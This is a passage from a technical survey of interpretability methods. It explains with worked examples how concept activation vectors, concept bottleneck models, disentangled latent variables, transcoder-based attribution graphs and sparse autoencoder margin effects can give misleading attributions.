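If single units mix properties, a researcher can look for a direction that represents one property. Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a popular method, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examined how it can mislead. To find a direction for "striped", the researcher collects images with stripes and a negative set, usually random images, then records each image's activations $h$ at some layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector $v$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images.

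The next step asks how the score $y_k$ of a class, such as "zebra", responds to a small movement along $v$:

$$S(x) = v \cdot \nabla_h y_k(x)$$

This is the credit for a dictionary feature without the factor for how active the feature is. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) then reports the share of images of the class for which the response is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images of class } k}$$

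The score discards the size of the response, which causes trouble when concept directions overlap. Take a class score that depends only on the direction of concept A, so that $y = a \cdot h$, where $a$ is a vector of length 1. The direction $b$ of concept B also has length 1, and its cosine with $a$ is 0.8. The gradient of $y$ is $a$ for every image, so

$$S_A = a \cdot a = 1, \qquad S_B = b \cdot a = 0.8$$

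Both responses are positive for every image, so both concepts score 100 percent. B's score would still be 100 percent if the cosine were 0.01, but it would drop to 0 if the cosine were −0.01. The part of $b$ perpendicular to $a$, $b - 0.8a$, has zero sensitivity, so B's score comes entirely from the overlap.

TCAV includes a statistical test that compares the score with those of random directions, but the test does not detect this error. In the example, a random direction scores either 0 or 100 percent, depending on its sign, so the average is about 50 percent. If repeated training always gives concept B a direction close to $b$, its score stays at 100 percent and is significant under the test.

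### Overlap in the model and overlap in the examples

Whether B's score is wrong depends on where the overlap comes from. If the model really encodes B along $b$, then adding B to an image moves the activations along $b$ and raises the output by 0.8. In that case the score is correct, though the model's designers may not want B to have this effect. Superposition makes some overlap of this kind unavoidable.

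The same cosine can arise when the model keeps the concepts perfectly separate. Suppose that adding A to an image moves the activations by 2 along $a$, and that adding B moves them by 1 along a perpendicular direction $b'$. The output is still $a \cdot h$, so B has no effect on it. But the images chosen as examples of B happen to contain A five times out of six, while the negative examples contain it one time out of six. The difference between the average activations of the two sets is

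$$v = b' + 2\left(\tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{1}{6}\right) a = b' + \tfrac{4}{3}\,a$$

This vector has length 5/3, so its cosine with $a$ is $\tfrac{4}{3} \div \tfrac{5}{3} = 0.8$. Scaled to length 1, it has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a TCAV score of 100 percent, as before. This time the score misrepresents the model, because adding B to an image would not change the output.

Balancing the examples tells the two cases apart. If A occurs equally often with and without B, the second vector becomes $b'$ and its sensitivity falls to zero, but overlap in the model would remain. A linear classifier can sometimes do better than a difference of averages on unbalanced examples, but if A and B always occur together, no classifier can separate them.

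Nicolson and colleagues studied this problem with Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn objects whose colour, shape and texture they could control. They trained one model on each of three versions. In the first, all combinations were equally likely, and the cosine similarity between the directions for "red" and "triangle" was not positive. In the second, every red object was a triangle, though triangles could have other colours, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together, and their directions were almost as similar as repeated estimates of the same direction.

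They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first model, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. In the second, "red" scored high as well. All 2,374 test images with striped triangles received the correct label. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the second model was unlikely to be using colour, which would make the score for red misleading.

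That conclusion is less secure than it looks. In the second version, every red striped shape is a triangle, so a network could classify red shapes by colour and the others by shape without making mistakes. Testing the model on red striped squares would show whether it does this. The cosines are also ambiguous, because the concept examples may have come from the same version as the training images. If so, both sets contained the association, and in the third version examples of red and triangle would have been interchangeable for any model. Probing the second and third models with balanced examples from the first version would isolate the models' own contribution to the cosines.

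Another experiment by the same researchers does hold the model fixed. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and looked for directions for the signs that dermatologists use, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. With random images as the negative set, these directions classified new examples with 50 to 65 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent when the negative set was images in which experts had marked the sign as absent.

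But the new negative set changed how the directions related to one another. The direction for regular vessels now had a cosine of 0.11 with the direction for irregular vessels, its opposite, and a negative or zero cosine with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set caused this positive cosine, and an invented example shows how it could. Suppose the average activations are (0, 0, 0) for no vessels, (1, 1, 0) for regular ones and (1, 0, 1) for irregular ones. The directions from "no vessels" to the other two have a cosine of 0.5 because both include the first coordinate, which represents only whether vessels are visible.

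The pattern vanished when the negative examples were random, although directions that barely beat guessing may not resemble anything. The model was the same, so the choice of examples must have caused the change. Many TCAV scores for the medical signs still agreed across layers, and irregular signs counted towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But Nicolson and colleagues judged neither set of directions good enough to interpret. Agreement with medical knowledge made the scores plausible, but it didn't show that the directions represented the concepts they were labelled with.

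Even when concept directions are accurate, a concept's measured influence on a class can change sign between layers. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the shape directions classified test images with more than 93 percent accuracy in every layer. Agreement between layers was scored from 0, when they split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, when they all had the same sign. The average score was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet, but 23 percent of the scores on Elements and 14 percent on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower.

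### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) proposes building concepts into the model instead of searching for them after training. One network $g$ predicts a short list of named concepts from the input, and a second network $f$ predicts the label from that list alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. In a model that grades arthritis from X-rays, one concept might be "bone spurs". Attributions to the concepts then seem easy to interpret, because every unit in the bottleneck has a name.

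The name is only as good as the training. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, compared three ways to train the two networks. Independent training teaches $f$ with the true concept values. Sequential training teaches it with the values that a finished $g$ predicts. Joint training adjusts both networks together to reduce

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}\big(g(x), c\big)$$

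where $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels $c$ count. The researchers built models with a single arthritis concept in the bottleneck and compared them with an oracle, a label predictor that receives the concept's true value. The table gives the error in the predicted grade for three of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

| Model | Concept 1 | Concept 7 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
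| Joint | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model does nearly as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than the oracle. The true value of concept 10 isn't enough to get the error down to 0.44, so the predicted value in the bottleneck must carry other information about the grade. True concept values have only a few levels, but predicted values are continuous, so a small difference, such as between 2.1 and 2.4, can encode severity. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) describe this problem as concept leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, crediting Mahinpei and colleagues (2021). An attribution to the leaky unit can correctly measure its effect on the output, but the unit's name misdescribes what produced that effect.

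Leakage also changes which concepts appear important. Margeloiu and colleagues compared integrated gradients for the oracle with those for the trained models on bird photographs. The attributions matched the oracle's with an $R^2$ of 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. The results for joint training depend on $\lambda$, which they set to only 0.01 for the birds, so a stronger penalty might reduce the leakage.

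They also mapped which pixels mattered for each concept. With all three gradient methods they used, maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps, including some in which the bird's eye was particularly important for unrelated concepts. The independently trained model had the same problem, so joint training cannot be the whole reason.

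A likelier explanation is that, in this version of the bird dataset, every training image of a species has the same concept labels. A network can therefore predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from its head, and a map that highlights the head would then be faithful. Margeloiu and colleagues instead suspect that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks. We cannot tell from the maps alone which explanation is correct.

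Raman and colleagues tested the concept predictors by changing the input. For each concept $j$, they defined a local region, the smallest set of pixels that suffices to determine it. Their strictest measure searches for the change outside this region that moves the prediction most:

$$\max_{x'} \; \big| g(x')_j - g(x)_j \big|, \quad \text{where } x' = x \text{ inside the region}$$

A value of zero would mean that nothing outside the region matters. This is a harsh test, because an adversarial search can disrupt many networks with images they would never encounter in practice. The researchers therefore also compared real images with the same true concept value, and covered the region of an unrelated concept. They found that many models rely on irrelevant input even when the training data contain no shortcut that rewards it. This differs from leakage, since a predictor can use the wrong pixels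 without passing on extra information about the label.

### Disentangled latent variables

Bottleneck models need labels for every concept. Disentangled representation learning tries to find separate factors without them, usually with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few latent variables $z$ and reconstructs the image from them. In the $\beta$-VAE, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

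The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder $q$ when its distribution over the latent variables for an image differs from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, in which the variables are independent. A larger $\beta$ encourages the encoder to give each variable a separate role.

In *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) put a classifier head on such latent variables and computed three attributions: from the image to the prediction, from the image to each latent variable, and from each latent variable to the prediction. Changing a variable's value and looking at the reconstructed image shows what the variable means. On handwritten digits, one variable controlled the thickness of the stroke, another controlled its tilt, and two had no effect. The image-to-latent attributions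 served as a check on these meanings. For the thickness variable, they were positive on the white parts of the digit and negative in the space around it.

The method had the same limit as concept vectors when two properties always occurred together. Klein and colleagues coloured the digits so that hue predicted the digit perfectly, and the encoder put both into a single variable. The method correctly gave that variable nearly all the credit for the prediction, but this didn't show whether the model used colour or shape. When the researchers broke the pairing in 5 or 20 percent of the data, the encoder captured more of the variation and the head used it.

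Wang and Jordan give a theoretical reason why such exceptions matter. Two features may be correlated without causing each other, so a model can't separate them just by making its latent variables statistically independent. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent normal variables with equal variance, then $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ are also independent, although each mixes both features. Wang and Jordan consider which combinations of values are possible. Features that vary freely within fixed ranges fill a rectangle on a scatter plot, even if some combinations are rare, and rotating the axes tilts the rectangle. They prove that this rectangular shape can identify the separate features under suitable conditions. Part of the rectangle is empty for the coloured digits without exceptions, as it is for the version of Elements where only triangles are red.

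On real images, the latent variables added useful detail but needed careful interpretation. In retina scans, the ordinary pixel map highlighted the top and bottom edges, which suggested that the model might be using trim marks as a shortcut. One latent variable captured most of the trim marks, but the head hardly used it and relied instead on two others, which tracked how sharp and how curved the outer retinal layer looked. Klein and colleagues concluded that the pixel map had led to a wrong interpretation. But the head receives only the latent variables, so if edge pixels do affect the prediction, they do so through variables the head uses, perhaps the one for curvature. The latent variables may therefore correct a reader's interpretation of the map without showing that the map itself was wrong.

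The model misclassified a photograph of a harmless mole as melanoma. The pixel map for this image was almost uniform, but the latent attributions linked the error mainly to the size of the mole and the brightness of the skin.

The penalty that encourages the factors to separate also limits how much information the latent variables can hold. Reconstructions therefore become less accurate, which makes it harder to see what a variable means by changing it. When this happens, Klein and colleagues use the image-to-latent maps, which do not need the decoder. The head's predictions also become less accurate because its only input is the compressed image. They acknowledge that other methods, such as contrastive training, predict more accurately but lack the interpretable variables.

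## Attribution graphs built on learned dictionaries

A learned dictionary, such as an SAE or a transcoder, avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with disentangled latent variables, because the original model still makes the prediction and the dictionary only describes its activations. Attribution graphs built on the dictionary's features can still mislead because the model's own features overlap, the dictionary fails to reconstruct part of the activation, or the edges extrapolate from slopes measured at a single point.

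### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to represent three features. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad w_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

The cosine between any two of them is −0.5. If features 1 and 2 are active at strength 1 and feature 3 is absent, the activation vector is $h = w_1 + w_2$, or about (0.5, 0.87). Projecting it onto the three directions gives

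$$w_1 \cdot h = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad w_2 \cdot h = -0.5 + 1 = 0.5, \qquad w_3 \cdot h = -0.5 - 0.5 = -1$$

Each active feature reads at half its strength, and the absent one gives the largest reading in size. This effect is called interference.

Neurons are poor units for attribution here. Suppose the next layer computes $y = w_2 \cdot h$, which equals 0.5. Activation times gradient gives the first neuron a score of −0.25 and the second 0.75. The first neuron's score is the sum of −0.5 from feature 1 and +0.25 from feature 2, but we can't tell that from the score alone. Rotating the axes separated the two properties in the fur and lighting example, but it can't separate three features here because two dimensions can't contain three perpendicular axes.

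A dictionary with the right directions and strengths gives feature 1 a credit of −0.5 and feature 2 a credit of 1. Both credits are faithful, since removing feature 1 would raise $y$ to 1. The dictionary therefore shows the interference but cannot remove it, because the interference is part of what the model computes.

The model can tolerate interference if features are rarely active together. When only feature 1 is active, the readouts of the other two are −0.5, and a ReLU sets them to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

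A dictionary's encoder has the same difficulty as the model. It usually consists of a linear map and a threshold. To report strength 1 for feature 1 whether it appears alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3, the linear map would have to send $w_2$ and $w_3$ to zero. But $w_1 = -(w_2 + w_3)$, so it would then send $w_1$ to zero as well. Even a dictionary with perfect directions will therefore report some strengths incorrectly. If all three features are active at strength 1, they cancel and $h$ is zero, so nothing that reads this layer can detect them.

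How much overlap matters depends on which features occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define an "effective interference" that combines the features' directions with statistics on how the features are used. In their experiments, SAEs with constrained architectures selectively reduced the overlap among features that were active together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also describes how a model can arrange correlated features so that interference strengthens the signal. For example, if two features 60 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, the readout along each direction is 1.5. A high cosine between two dictionary directions is therefore weak evidence that attributions to them are wrong.

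### From a prompt to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure that several later studies follow, and applies it to an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt.

They begin by replacing every MLP with features from a transcoder. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

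$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent and an average of 88 active features per token. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, an error of 21.7 percent and an average of 235 active features per token.

If the transcoder simply replaces the MLPs, its errors accumulate from layer to layer. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the 18-layer original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was demanding because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token but assigned it a probability below 80 percent.

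An attribution graph for a particular prompt includes an error node for each layer and token, which holds the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. Adding these differences back makes the outputs match the original model's exactly, but only on that prompt, because the error nodes are constants. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node cannot be followed any further.

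The next step is to freeze the attention weights and the denominators used for normalisation at their values on the prompt. A feature's input, before its threshold, is then a linear function of the earlier features. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^\top J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

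Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $J$ describes how a change in the residual stream passes through the frozen attention heads and skip connections to the target. The edge weight is again activation times gradient, but the gradient is of the target feature's input instead of the model's output. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes such edges as exact direct effects, conditional on the attention patterns and normalisation.

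That condition leaves out some important computations. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph for Haiku links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It does not show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally". The reason is presumably that the word before it matches the current one. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

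Pruning then reduces the graph to a readable size. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. Finally, they group similar features by hand and label the groups.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of chosen features. Reversing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added two numbers ending in 9. Reversing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but adding two numbers ending in 6 should have given 92. These results support the separation into pathways better than they support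 the graph's account of the exact arithmetic.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Let $P$ be the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is

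$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

If we trace influence backwards from the output, every path ends either at a prompt token or at an error node. The replacement score is the share that reaches the tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{\text{out},\,e}$$

The completeness score instead looks at the inputs of each node separately. If $b_n$ is the influence of node $n$ on the output (1 for the output itself) and $\epsilon_n$ is the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes, then

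$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_n b_n (1 - \epsilon_n)}{\sum_n b_n}$$

where the sum covers nodes with incoming edges. For example, suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node. That feature gets half its input from a prompt token and half from an earlier error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 1.8, or 0.67. An error early in a path takes away all the replacement credit that passes through it, while completeness still gives credit for the later steps.

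One of the published graphs for the 18-layer model, built with a cross-layer transcoder, has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the graph for the same prompt scores 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are almost the same, but with ordinary transcoders many more paths break off before they reach the prompt. The paths are also longer. On a prompt about capital cities, they averaged 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

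Shorter paths are easier to read but may be less faithful. On the capitals prompt, the graph from ordinary transcoders shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph collapses this chain into first-layer features. If the model uses the chain, the cross-layer graph describes the wrong mechanism despite its better scores.

Pruning also lowers the scores, because removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default setting produced a graph of 55 nodes with a score of 0.70. On unusual inputs, a graph may have few feature nodes even before pruning. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal began.

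Neither score measures faithfulness as defined earlier, because both are computed without intervening on the original model. A transcoder that reconstructs every activation on a prompt perfectly would score 1 on both, but it could still respond differently from the original model to any change.

### Testing the edges by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs against the original model by switching off features one at a time and measuring the change in later features. The influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so it is a good guide to which features affect which others.

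Predicting the actual changes was harder. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the original model and in the frozen, linear version that the graph describes. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they did slightly worse on the direction of the response and much worse on its size, so a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee more faithful edges. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation explains the errors in size.

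Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since replicated and extended the method with researchers from five organisations. Hanna and Ameisen used it on open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model continues with "an", and its graph includes features for "accountant", a word it has not yet produced. Switching off such features made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying random features did not help.

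The experiment also tested the graph's edges. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the "accountant" features and froze all the others, the effect was much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through intermediate features, as the graph shows. None of these changes had much effect on prompts whose correct continuation was the more common "a". The explanation therefore covers only cases where a model has to depart from its default.

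In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced graphs through FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer that turns noise into an image over several steps. They trained separate transcoders for image and text tokens at each of 16 layers. Each graph explains one feature at one step. Before pruning, the credits add up exactly to the feature's input, apart from a constant. Pruning kept about 42% of the vertices and 10% of the edges, and raised the average relative error of this sum by about 4 percentage points. This increase measures how much the pruned graph omits, but not whether the full graph is faithful to the model.

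Their interventions do test that. On ten sets of prompts, people compared images made with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which. One task was to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. For the same number of features, changing those chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. This suggests that the edges contain information beyond which features are active. But the graphs cover only the first 16 of 57 blocks. Mazur and colleagues also found their case studies by inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, so the successes may not be typical.

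### Features near the cutoff

An attribution graph includes only the features that are active before an intervention, though an intervention can activate others. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens with SAEs at successive layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Most of these SAEs are TopK SAEs, whose encoder gives every feature a score $p_j$. The $k$ highest scores, if positive, become the coefficients of their features, and all other coefficients are zero. In the public SAEs for Pythia-70M, $k$ is 16 and there are 32,768 features.

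A small change in scores can therefore cause a large change in coefficients. Suppose $k = 2$ and three features score 1.00, 0.60 and 0.58, so the SAE selects the first two. An intervention lowers the second score by 0.05. The standard graph predicts that the second feature's coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.55, but the feature drops out, so its coefficient becomes 0, and the third feature enters with 0.58. The error vector is 96 percent as long as the vector of true changes.

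Li defines a feature's margin as how far its own score must move to change whether the SAE selects it. The proposed margin graph uses the same slopes as the standard graph, but selects again. If $\widehat{\Delta p}$ is the predicted change in the scores and $z$ holds the coefficients before the intervention, the two predictions are

$$\hat{z}_j^{\text{standard}} = \begin{cases} z_j + \widehat{\Delta p}_j & \text{if } j \text{ was selected} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \hat{z}^{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big)$$

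Setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases on five public pairs of TopK SAEs. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in coefficients on average. The table gives the median error in predicting the effect of zeroing one feature, relative to the true change, so a prediction of no change would score 1.

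| SAE pair | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2, TopK | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5, TopK | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Li's own SAEs, Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.842 | 0.050 |

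The results separate two sources of error in the edges. Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the model's block is linear along the intervention, apart from a constant, so any remaining error must come from the block's curvature. Averaging slopes along the intervention, as integrated gradients does, and then selecting features again reduced the error on Li's own SAEs to less than 0.00001. Most of the margin graph's improvement over the standard graph comes from selecting features again. When Li pooled interventions of three strengths, the margin graph's error on the first pair was 0.033, compared with 0.516 when every feature's predicted score was kept but judged against the old cutoff.

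Most of the standard graph's error thus comes from the dictionary's selection rule, and very little comes from the language model. The ReLU SAE, which keeps every positive score, confirms this. Its coefficients grow smoothly from zero, so newly active features start small, and the standard graph's median error was only 0.075. But it reconstructed the activations less well, leaving 17 and 22 percent of the variance unexplained at its two layers, compared with 13 and 16 percent for the TopK SAEs on the same model and layers.

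On a fast graphics processor, rerunning the block for each intervention gave exact answers and was 3.5 times as fast as building the margin graph. The margin graph also lost its advantage when Li removed all 16 selected features at once on the first pair. Its error was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the standard graph.

### More accurate coefficients with worse predictions of the output

Li next tested whether the more accurate coefficients also predict the model's output better. The task was subject–verb agreement on the first Pythia-70M pair. For each of 4,893 interventions at layer 3, Li inserted the predicted layer-4 coefficients into the model and compared the resulting change in its preference for the correct verb form with the true change. The mean error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. The margin graph did worse than predicting no change, which gave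 an error of 0.237.

The reason lies in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Write the activation as $x = Gz + r$, where $G$ holds the dictionary directions, $r$ is the remainder and the constant term is left out. After an intervention,

$$\Delta x = G\,\Delta z + \Delta r$$

In the example with $k = 2$, $\Delta z$ swaps one feature for another at a strength of about 0.6, however little the activation moves. The decoded change $G\,\Delta z$ is then much larger than $\Delta x$, unless the two features point in similar directions. The language model has no such cutoff, so the change in the remainder must nearly cancel the decoded change. On the public TopK pairs, the median decoded change from the features that entered and left was 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole activation change.

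Li's test kept the remainder at its value before the intervention, so it inserted the jump without the change in the remainder that cancels it. The standard graph misses both the jump and this change, and the two omissions largely offset each other. A feature that switches on after an intervention may therefore reflect how the SAE describes the activation more than anything the model does. The test covers one task and one pair of SAEs on a small model, and Li leaves open whether better coefficients would help find more faithful circuits.

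The same problem affects paths through several layers. When Li decoded the predicted features at the middle layer before continuing to the third, the relative error at the third layer was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Passing the change through both blocks in the residual stream, without decoding it at the middle layer, gave a relative error of 0.053. Error nodes in transcoder graphs are also constant, so they may contribute to the errors that Ameisen and colleagues saw grow over several layers. Nobody has shown this directly, and the transcoders in that work use a different selection rule.

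### Transfer between training seeds

If an attribution graph describes the model, SAEs trained from different random seeds should yield similar graphs. Individual features often do not reappear in another SAE, so Li rewrote each feature of one SAE as a sparse combination of the other's features. When the two graphs are compared, a score of 1 means that the second reproduces the first exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty graph.

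Over the whole graph, including unselected features, these combinations scored 0.57, compared with 0.22 for matching features one to one. On the features that the first SAE had selected, the combinations scored 0.85, but this fell to 0.47 when the second graph kept only its own selected features, as graphs normally do. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Adding back the 10 percent of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the loss, compared with 11 percent for a random 10 percent.

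The two SAEs therefore describe much the same interactions but divide them among different features and select different ones. A feature's absence from an attribution graph is weak evidence that the model does not use it, especially if the feature scored just below the cutoff.

### Interference weights

An attribution graph for one prompt doesn't show how features interact in general. The natural way to describe general interactions is with virtual weights. The virtual weight between two features is the inner product of the direction in which one writes and the direction in which the other reads. Superposition makes these weights hard to interpret because, with millions of features in a residual stream of a few thousand dimensions, nearly all pairs overlap, including pairs that are never active together.

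Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph multiplies each weight by the source's activation and shows only active features, so it leaves out connections that are never used. Ameisen and colleagues did something similar for general weights, multiplying each one by how strongly its two features are active together. This removed many unrelated connections, but it also removes inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active alongside it.

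*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a trained one-layer transformer, which correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" with "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. An attribution graph that included the "utions" output would correctly show this edge, since the weight does raise that logit. However, the weight has almost no effect on the probabilities, because other paths outweigh it.

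The researchers therefore measured each weight's effectiveness, its effect on the output probabilities $p$:

$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits. A contribution that raises all the logits equally counts for nothing, like the shift $v$ in a softmax head. They also measured helpfulness, the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. Effectiveness put "utions" about three orders of magnitude below the most effective weights from "IN", and moved "E" up to second place.

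Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a weight's size did not reliably show whether it helped. Removing the least effective 70 percent of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. Even so, there were more helpful weights than the 2.9 million parameters in the original model. Removing interference made individual connections easier to interpret but did not reduce the model to a small circuit.

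Another way to find the connections that matter is to learn the attribution scores by training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component a score $s_i$, starting at zero. At every training step, they draw a random budget $k$ and compute

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

Each component keeps a share $\alpha_i$ of its own value and takes the rest from a run on a contrasting input. The method then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer. Because the budget varies, the method learns a single ranking that should work for circuits of any size. If training stopped after one plain gradient step, the scores would on average be a form of integrated gradients. Later steps can therefore correct errors that a fixed path leaves.

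The method scores highest on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares ways of finding circuits, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A faithfulness of 1 means that a circuit produces the same preference between two answers as the full model, so a method whose circuits matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that many of the circuits produce a stronger preference than the model does, which can happen when they leave out components that reduce it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is unbounded and add one based only on which answer is preferred. On that measure, their standard method did better than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others.

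They also applied the method to interference weights in toy models. The method trains on the loss, so a low loss alone would not show that the weights it keeps belong to the intended circuit.

### Training with sparse weights

All these methods analyse a model after training, when superposition is already in place. A more direct approach is to train a transformer in which the vast majority of weights are zero. Each unit can then interact with only a few others, so the model has less opportunity to spread a computation across many overlapping connections. Researchers found substantially simpler circuits in models trained this way and could trace them down to individual units and weights.

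Since the units are readable without a dictionary, these circuits have no error nodes and no selection cutoff. That removes two sources of unfaithful attribution, but a small circuit is faithful only if the model can still perform the task when everything outside the circuit is switched off. A fair comparison with a dense model requires circuits that pass this test equally well. Training also produces a new model, so even a fully faithful circuit in it is only indirect evidence about how an existing dense model performs the same task.

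## Finding influential training examples by similarity of representations

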